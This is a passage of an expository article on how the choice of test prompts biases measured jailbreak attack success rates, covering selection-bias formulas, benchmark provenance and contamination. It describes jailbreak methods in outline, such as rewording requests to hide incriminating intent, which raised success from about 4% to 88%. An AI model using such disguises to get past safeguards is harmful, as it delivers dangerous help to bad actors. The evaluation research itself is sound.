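# How the choice of test prompts distorts measured jailbreak success rates

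## What an attack success rate estimates, and how choosing prompts can bias it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to requests. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak attack changes a request to try to get the harmful help anyway. To measure how often an attack works, a tester applies it to each request in a list of harmful requests, sends the altered requests to a model and reports the share that succeed, called the attack success rate (ASR). Companies and academic researchers cite the ASR as evidence that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack works better than earlier ones.

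The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the list of test requests as well as on the model and the attack. Models comply with some harmful requests far more readily than others, and testers can rarely draw a random sample from all the harmful requests that people might send. They write the requests themselves or copy them from older lists, then drop the ones they find unsuitable. If those choices happen to favour requests on which the attack succeeds more often, the ASR rises even though neither the model nor the attack has changed. The lists are also short. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 requests and cite evaluations that used only 40 or 50, often with little or no record of how the researchers chose them.

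### One request through a test

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all help with baking. A tester assembles a prompt set of 50 plain baking requests, called base prompts, one of which asks for a lemon cake recipe. The tester applies an attack, which turns each base prompt into a disguised version of the same request, and sends that version to the target model, meaning the model under test. A judge (a person, a rule or another language model) then compares each reply with its base prompt and marks it 1 for success or 0 for failure. A reply about the history of lemon cake should get a 0 because it would not help anyone bake one. If 20 of the 50 requests get a 1, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%.

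The model might have answered some of the 50 requests without an attack. To find out, the tester also sends the plain requests. The share that gets a forbidden answer is the baseline rate. If the model answers 3 of the 50 plain requests, the baseline rate is 6%, and the attack has added 34 percentage points rather than 40.

Requests sent without an attack sometimes succeed, so the baseline is not always zero. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used public set, and also sent the requests unchanged. Under a judge that scored how specific and convincing each reply was, the plain requests never succeeded on Llama 2-7B or Qwen3-8B, but succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna-7B. One of the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna, so the plain requests alone achieved more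 than half that rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that some plain requests from JBB-Behaviors, another public set, also succeed on newer models, and suggests that updated safety policies may no longer forbid everything on the list. A high baseline can therefore point to a weak model or to requests that were never very harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the figure is a share of requests, not of attacks. If the tester tries ten disguises on the lemon cake request, that request still enters the average as a single 1 or 0, under some rule for combining the ten attempts. The base prompts are therefore the sample, and the tester faces the same problem as a pollster choosing whom to interview.

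### The rate on the set and the rate in the target population

If an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 baking requests, the result describes only those 50. People usually want to know how well the attack would work on baking requests in general. To estimate that, they must generalize from the prompt set to a target population, which is the full range of requests the claim is about, with a weight for each.

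Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the step from measured success rates to claims of superiority. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of the trial. Concluding that the treatment would also help other patients more is an inference that depends on how similar they are to the trial patients. Calling the treatment superior is a further judgement, because side effects or cost may matter as well as survival. The same distinctions apply when a jailbreak study reports a success rate of 0.65 for its own attack and 0.40 for a rival, but readers, and often the researchers, go directly from these numbers to the conclusion that the new attack is superior.

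To pin down what a rate is an estimate of, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model with three components:

- The success criterion fixes which replies count as undesirable for a given base prompt.
- The goal distribution gives every possible base prompt a probability. It is the target population in mathematical form.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources and information, for example whether the attacker could tune the attack on the target model itself.

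Together these define the probability that the attack, under the stated conditions, succeeds on a random request from the goal distribution. The ASR estimates that probability using the judge in place of the success criterion and the prompt set in place of the goal distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

The tester has to choose the goal distribution, because statistics alone can't determine it. The baking tester might weight requests by how often customers send them, or might give bread, cakes and pastry a third each because the developer cares equally about all of them. Both choices are legitimate, and they can produce different rates. A tester can also legitimately measure only hard requests. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is safer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a collection of hard requests, which the company took from real use and from people deliberately trying to break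 its models. Such a result applies to hard requests and is not an estimate of the rate for harmful requests in general.

Comparisons of ASRs can mislead when a study doesn't define the population its prompts represent. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of comparing categories of harm. Current practice allows a prompt set to test a model with much easier prompts on adult content than on hate speech, and the gap between the two ASRs may then reflect only that difference in difficulty. They add that the comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were representative of what users of a deployed system actually send.

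They set two requirements for any comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the two population figures are worth comparing. Jailbreak researchers have compared attacks given a single try with attacks given hundreds, which is close to comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its population figure. It can fail because the judge marks replies wrongly or because the prompt set departs from the goal distribution. The most visible departure is the inclusion of requests that are not harmful. But even with a perfect judge and only harmful requests, the measured rate can be wrong, and a short piece of algebra shows by how much.

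### How selection moves the rate

Suppose the target population has N requests, weighted equally for simplicity. For each request, let p be the probability that the attack succeeds, and let s be the inclusion probability, the chance that the request ends up in the prompt set. Both vary from request to request. The true success rate, which the tester wants to estimate, is E[p], the average of p over the whole population.

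The expected number of requests in the prompt set is the sum of the inclusion probabilities, N × E[s]. A request adds a success only if it is included and the attack then works on it, which happens with probability p × s, so the expected number of successes is N × E[ps]. Dividing the expected number of successes by the expected number of requests gives E[ps] / E[s].

The covariance of p and s is, by definition, Cov(p, s) = E[ps] − E[p] × E[s]. It is positive when the requests on which the attack does well are also the likelier ones to get into the set. Replacing E[ps] in the fraction gives

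expected ASR = E[p] + Cov(p, s) / E[s]

The last term is the selection bias. It is zero when a request's inclusion is unrelated to its chance of success, as a random draw ensures. The formula is exact if the tester fixes the size of the set in advance, and otherwise a close approximation for any reasonably large set. It assumes that the test uses fresh replies. If the tester reuses the replies that decided whether a request was included, multiplying p by s is no longer correct.

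Suppose the population is 1,000 baking requests, 500 about cake and 500 about bread. The attack succeeds on cake requests with probability 0.6 and on bread requests with probability 0.2, so the true rate is 0.40. The tester thinks of cakes more readily, so a cake request enters the test set with probability 0.9 and a bread request with probability 0.3. On average, the set has 450 cake requests, which yield 270 successes, and 150 bread requests, which yield 30. The measured rate is therefore 300 out of 600, or 0.50.

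The formula gives the same result. E[s] is 0.60 and E[ps] is (0.54 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.30, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.06, and dividing by 0.60 gives a bias of 0.10. The bias arises because the set has three cake requests for every bread request, while the population has equal numbers of each. Every request in the set is a proper baking request, and the judge has made no mistakes.

A tester with the opposite preference, who includes bread with probability 0.9 and cake with probability 0.3, would measure 0.30. Two careful testers could thus report 30% and 50% for the same attack on the same model. The bias depends on the relative chances of inclusion, not on how much of the population is included, so probabilities of 0.09 for cake and 0.03 for bread again give a measured rate of 0.50.

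The bias is the product of three numbers: the correlation between p and s, the standard deviation of p, and the standard deviation of s divided by its mean. In the baking case these are 1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the bias is 0.10. If the attack worked equally well on every request, the standard deviation of p would be zero and the choice of requests could not cause any bias. The more an attack's success varies from one request to the next, the more bias a given amount of selectivity causes.

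Survey statisticians have known this result for a long time. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a version that replaces inclusion probabilities with a record of who ended up in the sample. The difference between the sample average and the population average is then exactly the covariance between inclusion and outcome, divided by the share of the population in the sample. Meng calls this a trivial variation on an identity from Hartley and Ross in 1954. It holds however the sample was obtained, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so a judge's mistakes are a separate source of error.

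Meng also points out that nobody can estimate the covariance from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has the same inclusion status. The baking tester has the same difficulty, since the 600 requests and their marks contain no information about the 400 that were left out. To learn anything about the bias, the tester needs information from outside the set, either about the missing requests or about how the set was assembled.

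### Comparing attacks or models on the same prompts

A common reply is that levels do not matter much. As long as everyone uses the same prompts, the argument goes, a comparison between two attacks or two models is fair even if both rates are somewhat off. This is partly right. Let d be the difference between the two success probabilities on a given request. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

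expected measured difference = E[d] + Cov(d, s) / E[s]

So a shared prompt set gives an unbiased estimate of the difference if inclusion is unrelated to d, even if it is strongly related to p. Suppose attack A from the baking example has three rivals, and the tester uses the set with too many cake prompts for all four attacks.

| Attack | Success on cake | Success on bread | True rate | Measured rate | True lead of A | Measured lead of A |
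|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | – |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.375 | −0.05 | 0.125 |

The bias cancels in the percentage-point difference between A and B, because A leads by the same ten points on cake and on bread. It still changes the relative difference, since A succeeds a third more often than B in the population but only a quarter more often in the test set. A's measured lead over C is twice its true lead, and D is better than A in the population but well behind it in the test. These distortions occur even though all three comparisons use identical prompts. The same arithmetic applies if the rows are target models facing one attack, or one model with and without a defence.

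Economists face the same problem in randomised trials. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses a Chinese firm that asked its workers to volunteer for a study of working from home, then randomised among the volunteers. The study found large productivity gains. Randomisation makes the comparison sound for the volunteers, but workers who expected to do well at home may have been more likely to volunteer, in which case the gain for the whole workforce would be smaller. Andrews and Oster show that the bias in the average effect is the negative of the covariance between each person's effect and the weights that would make the sample representative of the population. The sign is negative because those weights are largest for the people least likely to take part. If taking part is unrelated to the effect, the bias is zero. Andrews and Oster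 credit Olsen and colleagues (2013) with a closely related result.

Their framework also covers trials in which researchers pick the schools or villages, which is closer to how researchers build a prompt set. They are most concerned about trials in which researchers choose places partly for the effect they expect to find there. They cite evidence from an energy-saving programme whose effects were larger at the early sites than at the later ones, even after adjustment for the sites' observable features. A shared prompt set does roughly what randomisation does in these trials. It makes the comparison fair for the requests in the set but provides no evidence about other requests.

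There is no general answer to how often a prompt's inclusion in a test is related to the difference between models, but training data can create such a relationship. If developers train a new model on a public prompt set, or on very similar requests, the model will improve most on the requests that later appear in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case, contamination of a benchmark by training data, to argue that repeating the same procedure is not enough for a valid comparison. Beyer and colleagues found the effect in an experiment, where a model trained to resist attacks looked more robust when they tested it on data from the same source as its training data.

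The condition also applies to companies' figures. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 32.5-point gap holds for cyber requests in general only if the requests in the set are typical in how much Astra improved on Sol. Including requests because they had jailbroken Sol would tend to make the gap too wide. Even with some selection of this kind, a gap this large probably means that Astra refuses more often than Sol, but the exact size of the difference is less certain.

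Giving different attacks different prompts would be worse. Using the same prompts removes from the comparison any bias the two rates have in common, as with attack B. It also reduces random error, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. By a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), comparing two models question by question, known as pairing, halves the variance of the difference if their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a coding test of 164 questions, two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing, but only 8 with it. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

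Even when attacks share the same prompts, other parts of the test can also vary. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on the same 50 requests. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged the content of the replies.

### Bias and random error

A confidence interval is the usual way to express uncertainty about an ASR, and the usual formulas assume that there is no selection bias. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions are random draws from an unseen, infinite population. The standard error of a success rate is then the square root of ASR × (1 − ASR) / n, where n is the number of prompts, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the error. Wang splits the random error into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question,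 and data noise, which comes from having drawn one set of questions instead of another "equally good" set. Selection bias is a separate error that arises when the set used is not equally good.

Beyer and colleagues compute that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 0.417 to 0.583, which they rightly take as evidence that typical prompt sets are too small for fine comparisons. The interval estimates the success rate on new prompts from the same distribution as the 150. If the 150 came from the tester who favours cakes, the true rate of 0.40 lies just outside the interval.

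Adding prompts makes this worse. Suppose the population is very large and the tester keeps collecting prompts the same way, so the measured rate stays around 0.50. With 60 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.63 and includes the true rate. With 600 prompts it runs from 0.46 to 0.54, and with 6,000 from 0.49 to 0.51. The interval narrows around the biased rate, so a larger set excludes the true rate more firmly. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". His example is a set of self-reported voting intentions from before the 2016 US presidential election, covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A correlation of only about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump made the estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

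Meng's calculation requires the size of the population, which nobody knows for harmful requests, so his figures do not carry over directly. But a similar calculation is easy for the baking example. A random sample of 24 requests from the population would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 24) = 0.10, which equals the tester's bias. However many prompts the tester adds in the same way, the result will be no more accurate, in mean squared error, than a random sample of 24.

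The phrase "effective sample size" has more than one meaning. Meng's version accounts for selection bias. The older and more common version, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, allows for the extra variance that comes from unequal weights but leaves out selection bias. In jailbreak testing, the term usually refers to the number of independent prompts that a partly repetitive set is worth. That number helps get the width of the interval right, but it doesn't account for bias. A set of 600 prompts with no repetition could have an effective size of 600 in this sense and still produce estimates centred on 0.50 when the true rate is 0.40.

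## Where the prompts come from: authorship, wording, harm categories and public exposure

A prompt set doesn't show which requests it leaves out, so the best evidence of selection is often the record of how people made it. Pollsters can sample from a register of voters, but nobody has a comparable list of the harmful requests that people send to language models. The companies that run the models have logs, which outsiders generally can't see. Even a complete log would cover only one company's users, and people planning serious harm have reason to avoid leaving a record. The log would also partly reflect the model's own behaviour, because a user may reword a request several times after the model refuses it.

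One partial substitute, suggested by Beyer and colleagues, is to pick out harmful requests by hand from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Another is a set of 38,961 crowd-sourced conversations with a red team, meaning people who try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) discuss this set in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and note that it contains whole conversations, not single requests checked for repetition and vagueness. Red-teamers are also playing attackers, so their requests may differ from those of people who want the harmful result.

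The main prompt sets consist mostly of requests written for them or taken from one another, and several were written using companies' usage policies as a guide. A usage policy lists what a company forbids, but not how often people ask for each forbidden thing or in what words.

### How researchers made the main sets

AdvBench is the oldest of the widely used sets. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to measure how well their own automated attack worked. Later researchers reuse one part of it, a list of harmful instructions on themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. Zou and colleagues give the list's size as 500, while Souly and colleagues count 520 and say that a language model generated them. Zou and colleagues describe the entries as things that most safety-trained models would refuse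 if asked directly, and they expected that the list might need to change as developers' prohibitions changed. This design was reasonable for showing that an attack can get past refusals, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how safe a model is in general.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* as a common standard after finding at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and several team members then wrote prompts by hand. The 510 prompts consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. The team also wanted a good share of requests that a search engine could not answer. In a small check, one team member tried 20 random prompts from each of several sets on Google and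 found answers for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the sampled HarmBench prompts with context.

Souly and colleagues made the opposite choice for their own set, StrongREJECT. Its 313 prompts ask for things that a person with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour, so replies are easy to grade and publishing them reveals little. Both choices are sensible, but they produce different kinds of requests. A model that refuses requests for rare knowledge more reliably than requests for common knowledge would do better on HarmBench's context prompts than on StrongREJECT.

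The sets also differ in whose rules they follow. StrongREJECT is based on five policies and covers only behaviour that all five forbid. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's policies alone for its 100 prompts, the JBB-Behaviors set, and pairs each prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. It describes the set as representative, which can only mean that the topics are varied, since there is no list of real misuse to compare it with. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 20 variations of each prompt in other styles and formats.

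AILuminate, from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, is far larger, with more than 24,000 prompts per language in 12 categories of harm, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren introduced version 1.0 in *AILuminate* (2025), with co-authors from many universities and from companies such as NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind. Version 0.5 had problems that its makers thought could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for version 1.0, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues used 264 prompts from the public set to test eight models against jailbreak attacks.

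### Why agreement between related sets is weak confirmation

Researchers often report results on two or three prompt sets and treat agreement between them as a check. This check is weaker than it looks because the sets share prompts, methods and in some cases authors. Zou and Wang, for example, worked on both AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) describe StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, and count over 5,700 papers citing this family of sets.

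| Set | Year | Harmful prompts | Relation to earlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Earliest of these sets |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | 200 prompts imitate AdvBench and a 2023 competition set |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | About 10% from AdvBench, 10% from a set called DAN, some from other sources |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | 18% from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and the 2023 competition |
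| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 | A derivative, according to Golchin and Wetter |
| AILuminate | 2025 | Over 24,000 per language | Successor to MLCommons's version 0.5 |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | 2026 | 264 | All from AILuminate's public half |

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 40%, but an old prompt set gives 60% because it contains too many of the requests on which the attack does well. A new set takes 45 of its 100 prompts from the old one, as JailbreakBench did from its predecessors, and the other 55 represent the target population perfectly. The new set gives 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 40% = 49%, which is still too high. If the makers of the new set had also imitated the old prompts when writing the other 55, both sets would give 60%, so the two results would agree but both be 20 points too high.

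The rate measured on each prompt set is the true rate plus an error that both sets share and an error specific to that set. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the shared error, so agreement is evidence that the separate errors are small or similar, but it doesn't show how large the shared error is. Removing duplicate prompts helps only with literal overlap. Golchin and Wetter removed the 25 StrongREJECT prompts taken directly from AdvBench before using StrongREJECT as a further test, but the remaining 288 could still share AdvBench's style and choice of topics.

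Even related prompt sets can produce very different baseline rates. Golchin and Wetter sent plain prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to the same ten models and found a mean baseline rate of 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench's 200 plain requests. The HarmBench rate was nearly three times as high, although that set imitates AdvBench and the same judge scored both.

### Openly incriminating wording

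The older sets use blunt language. Golchin and Wetter found that openly incriminating terms were heavily over-represented among the most frequent words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Some name a crime, and others, such as "without getting caught", show that the writer knows the act is wrong. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with harmful aims rarely write like this, so a model can do well on these sets by recognising a few telltale phrases. When they made the phrasing less overt but kept the aim of each request, the mean success rate across the ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench.

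The rise from 3.86% to 87.54% could mean that AdvBench is unrepresentative, or just that the rewording is another successful attack. A jailbreak attack changes a request so that a model stops refusing it, and Golchin and Wetter later use a repeated version of their rewording as an attack. If the rewording counts as an attack, 3.86% is the baseline rate, 87.54% is the ASR, and the result is no more a criticism of AdvBench than any other attack's high success rate would be.

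Which reading is better depends on how people with harmful aims write when they are not trying to get past a safeguard. If their requests read like AdvBench's prompts, the set's wording is fine and the rewording is an attack. If many of them use milder language from the start, milder prompts belong among the base prompts, and 3.86% is too low a baseline. Golchin and Wetter base their picture of real attackers on earlier work about deception and computer security. They have no sample of actual misuse requests, and their reworded prompts aren't one either.

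Still, even a small share of milder requests would raise the baseline rate considerably. If 90% of harmful requests are as blunt as AdvBench's and 10% resemble the reworded ones, the rate is 0.9 × 3.86% + 0.1 × 87.54% = 12.2%, about three times the AdvBench figure. With an even split it is 45.7%. These estimates are probably too high, because requests that are mild by accident may succeed less often than ones reworded on purpose. Golchin and Wetter also used different grading instructions for the original and reworded prompts, so some of the rise could come from the judge, though that probably doesn't explain most of an increase of more than 80 points. The experiment is strong evidence that wording affects refusals but much weaker evidence about which wording is realistic.

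Blunt wording can distort comparisons as well as baselines. An attack that works mainly by disguising incriminating words can raise success rates much more on AdvBench than on prompts without such words, whereas an attack that works in some other way may do equally well on both. A blunt prompt set would then exaggerate the first attack's advantage. Similarly, a defence that checks for suspicious phrases will seem better on a blunt set than it would be in use. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench help to detect models that refuse because of keywords alone, but they can't be used to detect models that miss harmful requests because the keywords are absent.

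The length, format and language of the prompts may also affect success rates. Beyer and colleagues criticize the common sets for consisting mostly of short, repetitive, single requests in English, and think this helps quite simple attacks succeed, such as translating a request into another language. In Mazeika and colleagues' results, attacks succeeded considerably more often on the HarmBench prompts that come with a passage of context. Those prompts also ask for different things, so their length and format may be only part of the reason.

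### Categories of harm and their weights

StrongREJECT has six harm categories, HarmBench seven, JailbreakBench ten, AILuminate 12 and SORRY-Bench 44. An overall ASR weights each category by its number of prompts, and these weights can differ a lot between benchmarks. Requests for copyrighted text make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts. Intellectual property accounts for 24 of the 264 prompts (9%) in the MLCommons jailbreak test, and StrongREJECT has no such category. Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low success rates on HarmBench's copyright prompts, which they attribute to a stricter judge that looks for the protected text itself. Including those prompts lowers HarmBench's overall ASR for reasons that have little to do with how well models refuse.

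Even when a test has the same number of prompts in every category, the overall result depends on how its makers defined the categories. The MLCommons test has separate categories for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, which together make up 2/11 (18%) of the prompts. If MLCommons had merged them into one category of the usual size, their share would be 10%. Maple and colleagues point out that SORRY-Bench, JailbreakBench and other sets each define their own categories, so a category's results in one set do not carry over to another.

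The weights can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose a tester uses the same attack on models X and Y, with these success rates:

| Model | Fraud | Hate speech | Half fraud, half hate speech | One quarter fraud, three quarters hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Y | 30% | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |

With equal weights Y is safer by 5 points, and with the other weights X is safer by 7.5. The order changes when fraud makes up 40% of the prompts. This share is X's advantage on hate speech (20 points) divided by the sum of that and Y's advantage on fraud (20 + 30). The order can change only if each model is better in at least one category. If Y had the lower rate in both, no choice of weights could put X ahead, although the size of the gap would still depend on them.

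Real models do differ in this way. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates averaged over models were fairly similar across HarmBench's categories, but that the pattern across categories differed substantially between models. Averaging over many models can thus hide the differences that make a ranking depend on how the categories are weighted.

The MLCommons results suggest that the effect of attacks also varies by harm category. Maple and colleagues sent 24 prompts per category to eight models, first plain and then under eleven attacks. The resilience gap is how many percentage points the rate of safe answers falls under attack.

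| Category | Resilience gap | Unsafe answers, plain (%) | Unsafe answers, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
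| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |
| All | 7.57 | 11.08 | 18.65 |

A tester who used only prompts about violent crimes and weapons, in equal parts, would report a gap of 14.7 points between plain prompts and prompts under attack. One who used only prompts about privacy and self-harm would report a gap of 2.4 points for the same models and attacks. The success rates under attack would be almost the same, at 17.3% and 18.3%, so nearly all of the difference between the gaps comes from the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most room to raise the success rate in categories where models reliably refuse plain requests, because there are more refusals to overcome.

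The broad contrast between violent crimes and privacy is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain, and small differences between neighbouring rows may not be real. Eight models and 24 prompts give 192 plain answers per category, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues state that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. They also kept prompts partly according to how other models answered them, which affects the baseline rates. When checked against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of the answers under attack. Its error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different, and their size in each category is unknown.

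Anyone with results by category can apply their own weights. For its test, MLCommons provides category results for the eight models combined, but withholds those for individual models until it can give them reliable margins of error. Readers therefore can't check whether different weights would change the ranking of the eight models.

### How training on published prompts makes a model look more robust

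AdvBench has been public since 2023, and copies of popular test sets spread across the web. A developer may deliberately train a model to refuse these prompts, or may accidentally include them in training text collected from the internet. Either way, the model improves most on the published prompts and their close variants, so its ASR on the test set falls more than its ASR in the target population.

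Training on leaked benchmark questions can improve a model's score on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but the size of the gain varies between benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tested this on two ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They trained one copy of a model on general instructions and another on a mixture that also contained benchmark questions, each repeated three times. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the second copy of a Mistral model got 98% of the leaked questions right, against 29% for the clean copy. On unseen TruthfulQA questions, it got 86% right, against 27%. On MMLU, which covers many academic and professional fields, the gain was large on leaked questions (89% against 45%) but small on unseen ones (48% against 41%).

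These experiments did not include jailbreak prompts, so they are only loosely comparable. A jailbreak set with many similar phrases is probably more like TruthfulQA than MMLU, because training on some of its prompts would help with the rest. If so, holding back a random half of a published set would not be a reliable test, because a model trained on the other half would still look better than it should.

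There is less direct evidence for jailbreak sets. The experiment that Beyer and colleagues cite for this effect examined the target replies that come with many prompt sets, which some automated attacks try to make the model produce. It did not compare success rates on seen and unseen prompts. Almost all of HarmBench's target replies begin with the same cheerful phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues attached a reply with that opening to a request for a blog post about a software library, then calculated the probability that various models assigned to the reply. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, even though the request was harmless.

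Beyer and colleagues think the likely reason is that these models' safety training included similar replies. If so, an attack that aims for the usual opening will do badly against such a model, partly because the model has learned to avoid that phrase. An attack that doesn't depend on it may do much better. The experiment is indirect evidence of leakage and doesn't measure how much leakage lowers an ASR.

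In a second example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, to resist one automated attack. The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently. Beyer and colleagues note that R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the target replies, but remains vulnerable to one that relies on them much less. Here too the model was familiar with a type of attack and its targets, which is different from having memorised the base prompts. Both kinds of familiarity would lower the measured ASR by more than they improve the model's general safety.

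HarmBench and AILuminate both include measures to limit the problem. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the HarmBench prompts for development and forbid researchers to tune attacks or defences on the other 410, or on prompts with the same meaning. This works only if researchers know the rule and follow it. MLCommons keeps half of the AILuminate prompts private, but its jailbreak test used prompts from the public half. MLCommons keeps the versions with jailbreaks applied secret, and Maple and colleagues plan to use prompts from the private half in future.

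### Why deleting leaked prompts changes the population

Testers who want to remove leaked prompts seldom have the model's training data, so they would have to use a detector that guesses from the model's behaviour whether it has seen a text before. Chai and colleagues show that this can fail in two ways. The detector misses some leaked prompts, which continue to distort the score, and the remaining prompts make up a different test.

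The second problem would persist even with a perfect detector. Suppose the target population is half fraud requests and half hate speech requests. On requests the model has not seen, an attack succeeds 70% of the time for fraud and 30% for hate speech, so the true rate is 50%. A test set of 100 prompts has 50 of each. Forty have leaked, 30 about fraud and 10 about hate speech, perhaps because the fraud prompts came from an older and more popular set. On leaked prompts, the attack succeeds 5% of the time.

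The full set gives 2 successes on the leaked prompts, 14 on the 20 unseen fraud prompts and 12 on the 40 unseen hate speech prompts, for a rate of 28%. Deleting all 40 leaked prompts leaves 26 successes out of 60, or 43%. That is much closer to 50%, but still too low, because the remaining set has twice as many hate speech prompts as fraud prompts. The tester could correct for this imbalance because the category of each prompt is known. Correcting would be harder if the leaked prompts differed from the others in some unrecorded way, such as how blunt they were.

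For an imperfect detector, let a be the share of prompts that have leaked, m the share of leaked prompts that the detector misses, and f the share of unseen prompts that it wrongly deletes. Chai and colleagues' formula for the expected score after deletion, written here for success rates, is

expected ASR = [(1 − a)(1 − f) × ASR on unseen prompts + a × m × ASR on leaked prompts] / [(1 − a)(1 − f) + a × m]

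In their experiments on MMLU, a strong detector missed about 14% of leaked items when they set it to delete 10% of the unseen ones. With those error rates, an average of 54 unseen prompts and 5.6 leaked ones remain in the example, and the ASR is just under 40%. The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are random within each group, which is doubtful for jailbreak prompts. A detector is more likely to mistake an unseen prompt for a leaked one if the prompt contains stock phrases, and models may refuse those prompts most often. Deleting them would raise the ASR and make the model look less safe than it is.

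Writing new prompts avoids the need for a detector. Beyer and colleagues propose that the makers of prompt sets release new test prompts regularly, for example every quarter. But each release may be easier or harder than the last, because its prompts come from new authors or from the same authors with new ideas. A change in a model's ASR between releases would then partly reflect the change in prompts. A tester can estimate that part by running both sets on a model whose training ended before either release came out.

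## Prompts that are harmless, vague or impossible to answer

Suppose the baking tester's set includes a request for the opening hours of a cake shop. The model answers, the judge marks the reply as a success, and the ASR goes up. The request doesn't belong in the test because answering it breaks no rule. In psychology, a test has content validity if its questions properly represent what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues take this to mean that, in a jailbreak test, complying with a base prompt should itself do the harm in question. Harmless prompts fail this requirement, and so do prompts that are impossible to answer or too vague for anyone to say what would count as compliance.

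### An audit of 160 test questions

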